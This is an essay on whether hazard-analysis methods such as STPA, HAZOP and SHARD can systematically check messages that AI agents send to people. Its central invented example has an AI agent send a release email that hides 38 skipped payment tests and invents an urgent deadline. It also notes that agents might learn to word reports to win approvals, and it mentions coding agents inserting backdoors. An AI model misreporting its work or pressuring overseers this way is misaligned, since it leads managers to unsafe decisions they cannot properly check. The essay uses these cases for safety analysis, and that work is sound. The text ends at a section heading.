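# Messages from AI agents to humans as control actions: can what they say be checked for hazards?

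## How hazard analysis treats a command, and what changes when the command is a message

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst describes a system as a set of decision-makers that issue commands and receive feedback, then asks how each command could be unsafe. In textbook examples, the commands go to brakes, valves and train doors. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, issues many of its commands as prose, such as an email, a chat reply or a recommendation to approve something. Whether an analyst can examine prose as systematically is easier to judge after seeing how STPA handles a brake command.

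Nancy Leveson of MIT published the theory behind STPA in 2004 and the method itself in a 2011 book, according to *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a guide from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Leveson and Thomas then wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a free manual for practitioners.

Older hazard analysis methods mostly start from component failures. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces one of the best known, fault tree analysis, to Bell Laboratories in 1961, where engineers wanted to know which combinations of failures could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. But some accidents happen even though every component works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and they produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software registered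 a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a problem of control and component failure as one of several ways to lose it. She reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry. Its use on the most capable AI models is recent, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is one of a handful of attempts.

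### Losses, hazards and control loops

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft, a leak of sensitive information, or even unhappy customers. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the closest town, and the plant's engineers have little or no control over either. They can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. For an AI system, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives an example of a hazard in which safeguards are inadequate for a deployed model's actual capabilities.

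Next the analyst draws the control structure, which consists of loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, program or organisation that makes decisions) issues control actions, which are commands meant to influence another part of the system, and gets feedback about what happened. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the thing it controls, and uses the model to choose its commands. ICAO's simple example is a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and turns the heating up or down to reach a target. Its process model is a single stored number. A human controller's process model is richer and can be wrong in more ways.

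Everyone involved can also hold the same wrong belief. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands exploded during a restart. According to Leveson, both the operators and the designers believed that the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor would not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat, which was reasonable given what they believed.

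A control action can be an instruction to a person, who need not always obey it. Leveson and Thomas model air traffic controllers' instructions to pilots as control actions, even though a pilot may refuse one when the safety of the flight requires it. STPA has therefore covered words addressed to people from early on, although distinguishing between commanding someone and merely informing them takes some care.

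### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. They list four ways a control action can be unsafe, say the list is provably complete, and apply it to the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) of an airliner. Part of this unit, Autobrake, applies the wheel brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff.

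| How the command is unsafe | What it looks like for the brakes |
| --- | --- |
| Not provided | The crew has armed the unit and the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing, but Autobrake sends no brake command |
| Provided | Autobrake sends a brake command during a normal takeoff |
| Wrong time or order | Autobrake sends the command too many seconds after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

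The last row applies only to continuous commands. If the designers replace continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, neither has a duration, and braking that ends too soon becomes a stop command that comes too early.

Engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were unsafe in every situation. The brake command in these entries is unsafe only in certain contexts, so Leveson and Thomas require every written entry to include the context as one of five parts. For the takeoff case, the source is Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, the context is "during a normal takeoff", and the last part is a reference linking the entry to a hazard, here that the aircraft slows down after the speed at which it must commit to flying.

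Two rules about the context are especially important when people and messages are involved. First, the context must be the actual state of the world. "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a badly written entry because the false belief is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs in a later step. Second, the analysis must assume the worst about everyone downstream. The pilots might notice the braking in time and switch the unit off, but the entry stays on the list because nobody would deliberately design a unit that brakes during takeoff just because an alert crew could intervene.

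The analyst then turns the entry into a requirement. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) has a template for each of the four types. The template for "provided" is "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", and filling in the blanks gives a rule that a programmer can implement and a tester can test.

The final step identifies loss scenarios, which describe the causes that lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. These causes can include the false beliefs discussed earlier. Suppose Autobrake sends no brake command after landing. One possible cause is that the anti-skid function makes the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero, so the unit's process model wrongly records that the aircraft has stopped. The analyst also looks for cases in which the command was correct but something else went wrong, such as a wiring error that keeps the command from reaching the brakes.

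### Too little, too much or the wrong way

Leveson and Thomas split the "provided" category into contexts where the command may never be safe, contexts where an insufficient or excessive command may be unsafe, and contexts where the command's direction may be unsafe. For example, braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe at any strength. During the landing roll, the aircraft needs braking, but Autobrake may command too little of it, or may brake one side harder than the other and turn the aircraft off its path.

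They add that amount and direction are relevant only when the command has a parameter. Braking force is one example, and the dose from a hospital pump that gives a patient painkillers is another. Thomas lists opioid overdose and underdose as separate hazards for the pump.

"Too much" and "too little" work well for braking force because its values have an order and the danger follows that order. If a given force is too weak to stop the aircraft on this runway, every weaker force is too weak as well. Analysts therefore don't need to list the infinitely many possible values. One threshold at each end separates the safe values from the unsafe ones, and engineers can debate where to put the thresholds. Direction works in a similar way, with an axis from left to right. "Excessive" and "insufficient" would have no meaning for a parameter without an order, such as a choice among forty unrelated maintenance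 codes. This hardly matters with only forty codes, since the analyst can check each one.

### What makes an analysis systematic

Thomas makes three complaints about fault trees, which can also serve as a standard for judging any rival method. Users have to rely on their own experience to find the causes at each level, with no systematic method. Nobody can check at any point that users have found all the causes, or that two users understand the system in the same way. There is also no rule for when to stop. Omissions can be obvious once someone points them out. For example, one fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system left out the possibility that the conflict alert appears and the air traffic controller does not see it.

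An analysis is systematic if a stated rule produces the entries, someone can check the entries for coverage, and a second analyst who applies the rule to the same system gets the same result.

For ordinary commands, Thomas shows how to pass the first two almost by brute force. An entry becomes a combination of controller, type, action and context, and a context becomes a combination of values of a few variables. For the command to open a train's doors, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. Each variable has two values, which gives eight contexts. His table reduces these to four rows because some values make no difference (if the train is moving, its alignment is irrelevant). A computer can generate every combination, and the engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a trimming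 exercise. Since the engineers don't add entries themselves, they can't forget one. However, a danger that depends on a variable nobody listed, such as ice on the platform, will not appear in any row.

*FASR* presents a tool for automatically identifying all unsafe control actions and demonstrates it on an aircraft brake controller. In a user study of nine people, most found the tool useful. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

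Repeatability is the weakest of the three even for machinery. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, collected the views of experts from five organisations, including the US and European aviation regulators. The experts were enthusiastic about the method, but the report warns that any safety analysis depends on the competence of the people who perform it, and that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator, without whom success is limited. This advice does not measure how often two teams agree, but if a method needs an expert facilitator, not every pair of analysts will apply it identically. It would be unfair to expect an analysis of messages to be more repeatable than an analysis of machinery.

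### From a brake to an email

Now let the command be a text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an email of 200 tokens, a few short paragraphs. Each position can hold any of the 50,000, so the number of possible emails is

50,000^200 = 10^(200 × 4.699) ≈ 10^940.

Including shorter emails barely changes the figure. Because email length is capped, the number of possible emails is finite, and Thomas's trimming exercise applies to them in principle. In practice, a computer that had read a billion emails a second since the Big Bang would have read only about 4 × 10^26 by now.

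Nearly all of the 10^940 texts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to check individually. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, given what came before, there would be 10^200 sensible emails. If only two did, there would still be about 10^60.

The number of possible emails would not prevent this kind of analysis by itself, though. Braking force has more possible values than there are emails, and two words cover them all. The bigger problem is that emails have no order that the danger follows. Some properties of an email can be ordered, such as its length, the number of people who receive it, or any figures and dates it contains, but a longer email is not reliably safer or more dangerous than a shorter one. Texts that look almost the same can also have very different effects. For example, "all tests passed" and "not all tests passed" differ by one short word. An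 analyst therefore has no scale on which to find a threshold between safe and dangerous emails.

### The release email

An invented example shows what this does to the analysis. A company sells software that handles payments. An AI agent runs the automated tests on each new version and writes to the release manager, the person who decides whether the version goes live. One afternoon the agent sends this:

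> All 412 tests that ran have passed. Release by 18:00 or we lose the contract.

In fact the test run skipped 38 tests, all of them for payments, and the contract deadline is next week.

The loss to avoid is customers losing money, and the hazard is a live version with untested payment code. Three of the four types carry over to the email fairly easily. The fourth, duration, does not apply because sending an email is not a continuous action. The agent might never write to the manager, or it might write after the manager has already decided. This afternoon's error falls under "provided", and its five-part entry is easy to write: the AI agent provides the release email while 38 payment tests have not run, with a link to the hazard.

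This entry is correct STPA. The context is the true state of the tests, and the email still counts as unsafe even if a careful manager might ask about the missing 38. But the entry is hard to turn into a requirement. The meaning of "The agent shall not provide the release email while payment tests have not run" depends on what counts as the release email. If it means any email about the release, the rule also blocks "38 payment tests did not run, please hold the release", which is the message the manager needs. If it means this exact text, the agent can change one word and still comply. The brake command didn't raise this problem because it was clear what counted as a brake command.

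The broad reading is sometimes enough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis, and one hazard it lists is emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved. A program can count the unresolved errors and hold the report until there are none, without checking what the report says. This works when the report can wait until someone fixes the errors. It is not enough for the release manager, who has to be told something, because the safety of the release depends on what the message says.

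So the analyst has to examine the content of the message, which has at least three faults. The opening sentence is true but misleading, because a busy reader takes "all 412 tests that ran" to mean all the tests. The email omits the fact that 38 payment tests did not run. It also pressures the manager with a false deadline, which leaves less time to ask the question that would have exposed the other two faults. Checking each sentence for accuracy would catch only the deadline.

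The faults overlap but are distinct. Adding "38 payment tests were skipped" would correct both the misleading impression and the omission, but the pressure would remain. Deleting the opening sentence would remove the misleading claim, but the manager still would not know about the 38 skipped tests.

The manager lacks one particular fact, and to name it the analyst must already know what the decision depends on. Calling the email "too little information" describes the problem as one of amount, which is inadequate. The agent could make the email many times longer by attaching the names of all 412 tests that passed, and the manager would be no better able to decide.

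Judged by the three tests, the word "provided" helps very little with this email. It produces one entry, and the analyst has to imagine the rest. One analyst might write down "the agent gives a misleading test summary" and stop. Another might think of the false deadline and miss the skipped tests. Neither has a list to check the entries against, as the train engineers had with their eight contexts, so neither can tell whether anything is missing.

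## The view that the standard method already covers messages

A defender of STPA could say that the method is fine and the release email only exposes a weak entry. "Provided" is just one part of an entry. The analyst also considers the context and the command's parameters, and looks at causes in a later step, and should find a bad email in at least one of these places.

This view has two versions. In the first, an email is a control action, and its content is part of the context or the parameters. In the second, an email to a manager is feedback, so bad content appears later in the analysis, as the reason the manager made a bad decision.

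### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types are "provably complete", and the argument can be reconstructed as follows. In a given context, a controller either gives a command or does not. If a hazard follows because the controller gave no command, the entry belongs under "not provided". If a hazard follows from a command that would have been safe at another moment, the fault is timing. If the command began at the right moment but ended at the wrong one, the fault is duration. Any other hazardous command goes under "provided".

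Every unsafe command fits one of the types on this list, because "provided" covers whatever the other types leave out. This holds for emails as well as for brake commands. Of the 10^940 possible emails, every one that would be dangerous to send at a given moment has a place in the table, and nearly all of them fall under "provided". The proof lets analysts classify unsafe emails they have already found, but it does not help them find any.

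An experiment in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows how much analyses can vary despite the proof. The tool has a language model draw the control structure, then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, so it cannot overlook a type. Four models analysed the same system under the same settings. GPT-4o produced 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Each control action has four slots, so GPT-4o must have listed at least 12 control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 at least 62.

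Both models considered all four types for every action they had listed, but they disagreed about what the actions were, and the proof doesn't cover which actions to list. Repeating the analysis with one model doesn't resolve that disagreement either. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned exactly 128 entries in each of three runs, but its results weren't consistent with those of either of the other models.

### Content as a parameter

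An analyst can record more about an email than that it was "provided". Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an entry to include the command's parameters, such as the descent rate that a pilot programs. Their entry for too little braking describes both the command ("with an insufficient level of braking") and the circumstances ("during the landing roll"). An entry about an email can likewise describe its content and the circumstances in which it is sent.

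Suppose the analyst treats the release email as a form with three fields: how many tests passed, how many did not run, and when the contract deadline is. The agent can get each field right, get it wrong or leave it out, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 kinds of release email. Any analyst who starts with these three fields gets the same 27 and can go through them one at a time, much as Thomas's engineers went through the eight contexts for the train doors. This afternoon's email has the right number of passes, no number for the skipped tests and the wrong deadline.

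This is a big improvement on a single entry, but an email can still do damage outside the chosen fields. For example, an agent might write "412 passed, 38 skipped as usual, deadline next Thursday" when it has never skipped these tests before. All three fields are right, but "as usual" is false and could reassure a manager who ought to worry. Like the ice on the platform, the phrase depends on a variable that nobody listed.

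The prompts about amount and direction do not fill the gap, since "as usual" is neither too much nor too little of anything.

### Replacing "control action" with "statement"

*Unsafe Communication*, an appendix to a guide for flight-test teams, treats voice communication as one kind of control action and adapts the four types by changing the noun to "statement". A team can get into trouble by leaving out a statement, making an incorrect one, making one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or making one that lasts too long or not long enough.

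This fits radio well. If nobody mentions a problem with the aircraft, the control room may go on to the next test point without knowing about it. A radio call, unlike an email, also has a duration, so someone can hold the transmit button too long and stop everyone else from speaking, or let go too soon and cut off their own message.

The flight-test version also adds the word "incorrect", changing the second type from "providing the control action" to "providing an incorrect statement". The added word gives the team a question to ask about content, but it also breaks the proof of completeness, because the second type no longer covers every case the other types leave out. "All 412 tests that ran have passed" is correct, arrives on time and is about the right length, so it belongs to none of the four types. A team could stretch "not long enough" to cover a statement with something missing,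 but then they would have to know what was missing.

Flight-test teams agree on a communications plan beforehand, and the appendix treats it as a contract, so a team can compare what someone said with what the plan required. But the agent in the release example has no such plan.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes a similar change in its guideline for applying STPA to AI systems. Its second type is "providing the control action or providing the incorrect control action", which keeps the original wording, so the proof still holds. But the questions that follow group "incorrectly providing" with *not* providing, so two analysts could both follow the guideline and put the same bad message in different columns.

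The worked example has a related problem. A judge enters a defendant's details into COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The example lists "the judge does not provide the key information" under "not provided", even though the judge may have filled in the rest of the form. An incomplete form is a different fault from a missing one. A program can easily detect that no form has arrived, but detecting that a form lacks something important is much harder, because the program needs criteria for what is important.

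### Commands, feedback and other information

The other version of the view starts from the control structure diagram. Leveson and Thomas sort its arrows into control actions, which run downwards; feedback, which runs upwards; and other information, which can run sideways between controllers at the same level.

They use several criteria to distinguish control from other interactions. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. It typically supervises whatever is below it, monitoring it and intervening when necessary. Control is also closely associated with authority. Influence alone does not count as control. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but has no authority over it and does not manage the airspace.

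The table applies these criteria to four messages that an AI agent might send. The last is to a subagent, a second AI program that does part of the agent's task.

| Message | Authority over the recipient? | Supervises the recipient? | Kind of arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "412 tests passed, 38 did not run", to the release manager | No | No | Feedback |
| "Test this baby for sepsis", to a physician | Depends on the hospital's rules | Depends on the hospital's rules | Feedback or control action |
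| "Please install the new version tonight", to a customer | No | No | Other information |
| "Run the payment tests", to a subagent | Yes | Yes | Control action |

The table leaves out purpose because it hardly distinguishes these messages, any of which an agent could send in pursuit of a goal. The actual release email is hard to classify because "Release by 18:00" is phrased as an order and has an obvious aim. But the agent neither supervises the manager nor has authority over them, so on balance the email is feedback.

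The order to the subagent is the easy case. It also shows that one agent can occupy two places in the diagram, since the test agent commands its subagent and answers to the manager. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. Their framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, where agents routinely have both roles.

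Clinical recommendations are harder to place. Rismani and colleagues had this difficulty with a system under development at a Dutch hospital, which predicts sepsis in premature babies and raises an alarm when the risk is high. If physicians are free to ignore the system, the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the system moves above them in the diagram and the alarm becomes a control action. A change in hospital policy can therefore move the alarm to a different step of the analysis even if the software stays the same. Habit might have the same effect in practice if a tired physician follows every optional alarm.

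The analysis could miss the email to the customer altogether. One step of STPA examines control actions, and this email is not one. The next step examines feedback and other information, but mostly to explain why a controller in the diagram made an unsafe decision. If the customer is not in the diagram, there is no customer decision to explain, so nothing prompts the analyst to examine the email. The analyst can easily fix this by drawing the customer as a controller who decides when to install the software, but only if they think to do so.

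### Does the choice of arrow change the findings?

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. In their example, an analyst mislabels a control action as feedback. The analyst therefore does not consider what happens if it is missing or delayed during the step on unsafe control actions, but finds the same scenarios in the next step, which covers missing and delayed feedback. The example does not include the case that matters here, a message that arrives on time with bad content.

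If the analyst draws the release email as feedback, the control action becomes the manager's approval, and the unsafe control action is approving the release while 38 payment tests have not run. The analyst asks what false belief could lead to this, and one answer is that the manager thinks every test ran. The analyst then asks where that belief came from. Leveson and Thomas offer four possibilities: the controller received incorrect information, misread or ignored correct information, did not receive it in time, or could not have received it because the design never included it. They also mention sensors that are correct but misleading, such as one on a locked wheel that gives a speed of zero while the aircraft is still sliding along the runway. Similarly, "All 412 tests that ran have passed" is correct but could lead the manager to think every test ran.

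The standard method therefore does cover misleading content. Classifying the email as feedback may even improve the analysis, because this step has prompts about content and "provided" has none.

It also helps with omissions. Leveson and Thomas start from a controller's responsibilities and work out what feedback it needs. Autobrake has to brake after landing, so it needs a signal that there is weight on the wheels to detect that the aircraft has landed. The release manager has to keep untested code from going live, so they need the number and subject of the skipped tests to know which tests did not run. This gives analysts a rule for choosing the fields of the email, which the 27 rows lacked. Analysts who disagree about the fields can at least go back and argue about the manager's responsibilities.

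But drawing the email as feedback can lead the analyst to overlook why the agent wrote it. If the email is a control action, the analyst has to explain the agent's decision, and might discover that its developers rewarded it for getting releases out quickly. If the email is feedback, most of the prompts are about sensor problems, such as failures, power loss, delays, inaccuracy and tampering by outsiders. Unlike a sensor, an agent could learn in training to word its reports to get approvals. An analyst working through the sensor prompts might conclude that the test summary is inaccurate and ask for a more accurate one, without noticing that all the inaccuracies favour release.

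Pressure is also hard to find this way. The deadline in the release email is false, so it counts as "incorrect information". If the deadline were 18:00, the sentence would be true but could still rush the manager past the question about skipped tests. None of the four possibilities describes a true sentence that hurries the manager even though they receive it on time and understand it correctly.

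### How published analyses wrote their entries

Three analyses of AI systems include entries about messages or other outputs, and they differ in how much of the content they specify.

| Analysis | Entry | Content | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | An engineer gives chat commands when the model is operating normally | Not specified | Specified |
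| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | A coding agent writes code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content | Specified | Not specified |
| Rismani and colleagues | A warning system raises a false alarm | Fixed, as there is only one alarm | The baby's risk is low |
| Rismani and colleagues | A judge enters incorrect information into COMPAS | Only "incorrect" | Only the routine task |
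| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | A tool emails a report while validation errors are unresolved | Only through automatic checks | Specified |

The chat commands come from an analysis of an AI coding agent used inside the company that built it. Every entry for them describes an engineer who gives no command when the model is failing at its task, gives one too late, or gives one before the model has finished. No entry covers what the engineer types, such as a dangerously vague instruction. Read literally, the entry in the table also classifies every ordinary instruction to a working agent as unsafe. The broad reading of "release email" had the same defect.

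The missing context matters less in the entry about code, since a backdoor in the company's software is unsafe in almost any circumstances. Few sentences in an email are unsafe that consistently, and a request such as "Please release the new version" is harmless on most days.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has no separate entries for the coding agent's messages to people, although another part of the study considers how the agent's explanations can anchor a reviewer. The messages are feedback in the study's diagram, so their faults appear among the causes. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into more general types. These types include feedback that is false or fabricated, feedback that is accurate but measures the wrong thing, and signals that are ambiguous or partial. The misleading sentence and the missing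 tests in the release email would both fit among these, but none of the types describes a message that pressures its reader.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to treat messages as feedback, but it's weak evidence that the results are systematic. According to the study, using a language model does not guarantee full coverage, and different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources. Under a different structure, some of the feedback could count as control actions.

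The sepsis alarm is easier to analyse than any of this because it has only one possible message. Rismani and colleagues list four faults: no alarm when the risk is high, a false alarm, a late alarm and too many alarms. The first three depend only on context, such as whether the baby is actually at risk. The fourth is a fault in a series of alarms and may not be a fault in any one of them.

They also analysed image generators, whose output is as open-ended as an email. One entry describes developers choosing a poor threshold for the safety filter, which lets harmful prompts or images through. A threshold is a number, so "too high" and "too low" apply again. The analysis doesn't have to list harmful images, but somebody still has to decide what the filter should count as harmful.

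*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats its emailed report similarly, but in more detail. Errors from eight automatic checks on the analysis block the email. The checks look for problems such as vague language, overconfidence, unverified standards and missing limitations, and an engineer can override the block only with a written justification. This is probably the best existing example of moving content into context, because it turns properties of a text into a condition that a program can evaluate before sending. But the checks match patterns and structure, so a clearly worded, suitably modest and completely wrong hazard would probably pass.

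### Writing the release email as a proper entry

Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to put the outcome where the context should be. "Autobrake provides the brake command resulting in a collision" is a bad entry because designers can't learn from it when braking is unsafe. The same objection applies to the obvious entry for the release email, "the AI agent provides a misleading email". An email misleads someone by giving them a false belief, which happens after the agent sends it. "Misleading" therefore describes an outcome, and a programmer can't learn from the entry what to prevent.

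The objection defeats this entry, but not every entry about content. "Insufficient" also judges braking by its result, which is that the aircraft fails to slow down enough. Leveson and Thomas still use the word, alongside a proper context, and in the matching constraint they replace it with a minimum level of braking that the engineers still have to determine. An analyst can use "misleading" in the same way at first, but has to replace it with a description of the text and of the true state of the world before the analysis is finished.

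For this afternoon's email, that gives two entries, both linked to the hazard of a live version with untested payment code:

- The AI agent provides a release email that gives the number of passed tests and leaves out the skipped tests, while 38 payment tests have not run.
- The AI agent provides a release email that gives 18:00 today as the contract deadline, while the deadline is next week and 38 payment tests have not run.

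Neither entry mentions what the manager believes, so anyone with the email, the test log and the contract could check both entries when the email is sent. The first becomes a usable requirement: the AI agent shall not provide a release email that leaves out the skipped tests when any payment test has not run. The agent can no longer get around the rule by changing a word, and the rule allows the message "38 payment tests did not run, please hold the release".

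The pressure is harder to write down as an entry. A rule against warning about losing the contract while payment tests have not run would make the agent withhold the deadline even if it were real and the manager needed to know about it. The sentence is pressuring partly because of how the agent words it and what it leaves out. An analyst working from the manager's responsibilities would have found the skipped tests, and probably the deadline, but not the pressure. That approach produces a list of facts the manager needs, and the email could state all of them correctly and still put pressure on the manager.

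## The view that engineering guidewords can be applied to what a message says

The word "provided" gives an analyst one entry for the release email and no further questions to ask about its content. An older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), supplies more questions. A team takes a short list of guidewords, such as "more" and "part of", and uses each one to ask how an item could deviate from what its designers intended. The items were originally pipes in chemical plants, but on this view they can also be emails.

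### HAZOP and the design intent of a pipe

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces HAZOP to work that Lawley published in 1974 for the chemical industry. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) lists the steps of HAZOP and illustrates them with a line that carries hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank and then to a reactor.

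The team chooses a stretch of pipe and states its design intent, which is what the pipe should carry, where to and at what rate. It then lists the attributes that matter, such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition, and combines each one with each guideword. "No" combined with "flow", for example, gives the deviation "nothing flows". The team asks what could cause this (storage has run dry, or a pump has failed) and what would follow (the reactor gets no feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger). If a deviation has a plausible cause and a hazardous effect, the team recommends a change, in this case an alarm for a low level in the settling tank. Otherwise it writes down why the design is acceptable.

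| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a pipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No part of the intention happens | Nothing flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The pressure is too high |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The temperature is too low |
| As well as | Everything intended happens, and something else too | Water gets into the hydrocarbon |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | One component of a mixture is missing |
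| Reverse | The opposite happens | The liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something different happens instead | The plant is starting up or under maintenance |

HAZOP's "more" and "less" need a quantity, so they have the same problem with emails as STPA's "too much" and "too little". A team can apply "as well as" and "part of" without a scale that runs from safe to dangerous. For example, it can look for water in the hydrocarbon, which is a different fault from too much hydrocarbon. This is the main reason to think HAZOP could work better than STPA's "provided" on the content of an email.

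HAZOP needs a design intent because, as Qi and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. STPA judges a command by whether it leads to a hazard, so an analyst can use it even if nobody wrote down what the command should say.

### SHARD and flows of information

Pumfrey adapted HAZOP to software in the mid-1990s and tried it out with engineers at British Aerospace. The result, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), examines the flows of information between parts of a computer system. Pumfrey treats each transmission as a service that delivers a piece of information, with a specific value, at a particular time. Five guidewords cover the ways this can go wrong:

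- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when there should be none.
- Early: it arrives too soon.
- Late: it arrives too late.
- Value: it arrives, but it is wrong.

The analysis starts at the system's outputs and works back to its inputs. This saves effort, because if no error in an output could be hazardous, the flows that feed only that output need little attention. In one trial, engineers studied the messages that two missile launchers on a frigate exchange to avoid firing at the same time. At the first day's meeting, they identified the backup data link as a concern, as the company already had in its own analyses.

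An analyst examines a flow once, however many messages pass along it. If "release emails to the manager" is a flow, the analyst can apply four of the guidewords without considering the 10^940 possible texts. Only "value" concerns what the messages say. The other four largely overlap with STPA's types, since omission resembles "not provided", and early and late resemble "wrong time".

### Errors that the recipient can detect

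Early versions of SHARD had six guidewords because Pumfrey divided wrong values into "coarse" errors, which the recipient can detect, and "subtle" errors, which they cannot. A number outside the possible range is a coarse error, and a wrong number within the range is a subtle one.

The same error in a message can be coarse for one reader and subtle for another. Any reader can see that an email saying "412 of 400 tests passed" is wrong. If the email says "All 412 tests that ran have passed", only a manager who remembers that there are 450 tests in total could work out that 38 are missing. Since language models rarely produce text that looks broken, most of their errors are probably subtle.

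The engineers who tried the six guidewords on an aircraft subsystem found this distinction hard to grasp. They weren't sure whether "detectable" meant that a check could catch the error in principle or that the design included such a check. A later study of a car's braking system showed that the question also applies to missing and late information. Pumfrey therefore went back to a single "value" guideword and moved detectability to a separate column, where the analyst first asks whether any check could catch the error and then whether the design has one.

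The release email shows why both questions are useful. The manager could discover that the deadline is false by opening the contract, so the error is detectable in principle. But nothing in the process makes the manager open it, and the email leaves them little time to do so. The separate column also fits STPA's rule about people downstream, because the deviation stays on the list even if somebody might catch it.

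### Messages between people and robots

SHARD's flows run mostly between pieces of software. HAZOP-UML covers interactions with people, using the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software design. One of these, the sequence diagram, shows who sends what to whom and in what order. The analyst applies the guidewords to elements of the diagrams, including each message.

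Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, illustrates the method with a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up. The messages can be physical (a patient pulls on the handles), cognitive (a gesture or spoken words) or indirect (someone uses a control panel). The method also covers conditions that should hold during a task, such as the robot being in front of the patient during standing up. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. Guiochet applies six guidewords to each of the task's nine conditions, which gives 54 possible deviations.

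All the messages in the standing-up example are physical. A pull on a handle has a force, so the guidewords "more" and "less" work as well for it as they do for a brake. They are harder to apply to spoken words. Guiochet acknowledges that analysts may interpret the same guideword differently, and that HAZOP has no systematic way to adapt its guidewords to a new field.

### An agent that calculates insulin doses

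In the University of York doctoral thesis *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) applied both methods to programs that talk to patients. Aftab used HAZOP-UML on a prototype agent that calculates insulin doses for people with gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The patient types their weight and trimester. The agent multiplies the weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester, and replies with a total daily dose.

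The thesis prints a selection of the deviations:

| Message | Guideword | Deviation | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient gives weight | Less | The agent reads 70 as 7 | Major |
| Patient gives weight | As well as | The patient adds that they are tired, and the agent loses track of the task | Major |
| Patient gives weight | Other than | The patient answers in pounds, and the agent assumes kilograms | Catastrophic |
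| Patient gives trimester | More | The agent records the wrong trimester | Major |
| Agent gives dose | No | The patient gets no dose | Major |
| Agent gives dose | Less | The agent suggests a wrong dose | Major |

Confusing pounds with kilograms is the most serious case. A patient who weighs 154 pounds weighs about 70 kilograms, so in the third trimester the formula gives 70 × 0.9 = 63 units of insulin a day. If the agent reads the number as kilograms, the result is 154 × 0.9, or about 139 units. This error is also subtle in Pumfrey's sense, because some people do weigh 154 kilograms and a check that rejects impossible weights could accept the number.

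Aftab credits the step-by-step procedure with finding this case and suggests that a less formal analysis might have missed it. That is plausible, but the guideword "other than" does not mention units, so the analyst still had to think of them. Another analyst might have put the same error under "more", since 154 is more than 70. Aftab proposes that the agent ask for kilograms and repeat the values back before calculating. It has to repeat the unit too, because a patient who typed "154" would confirm "154".

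The error is in the patient's message, and the agent misreads it. The agent's own message is the dose, which is easy to judge because the formula gives the correct one. An analyst examining an agent's email would have no such formula.

### A telephone agent for cataract patients

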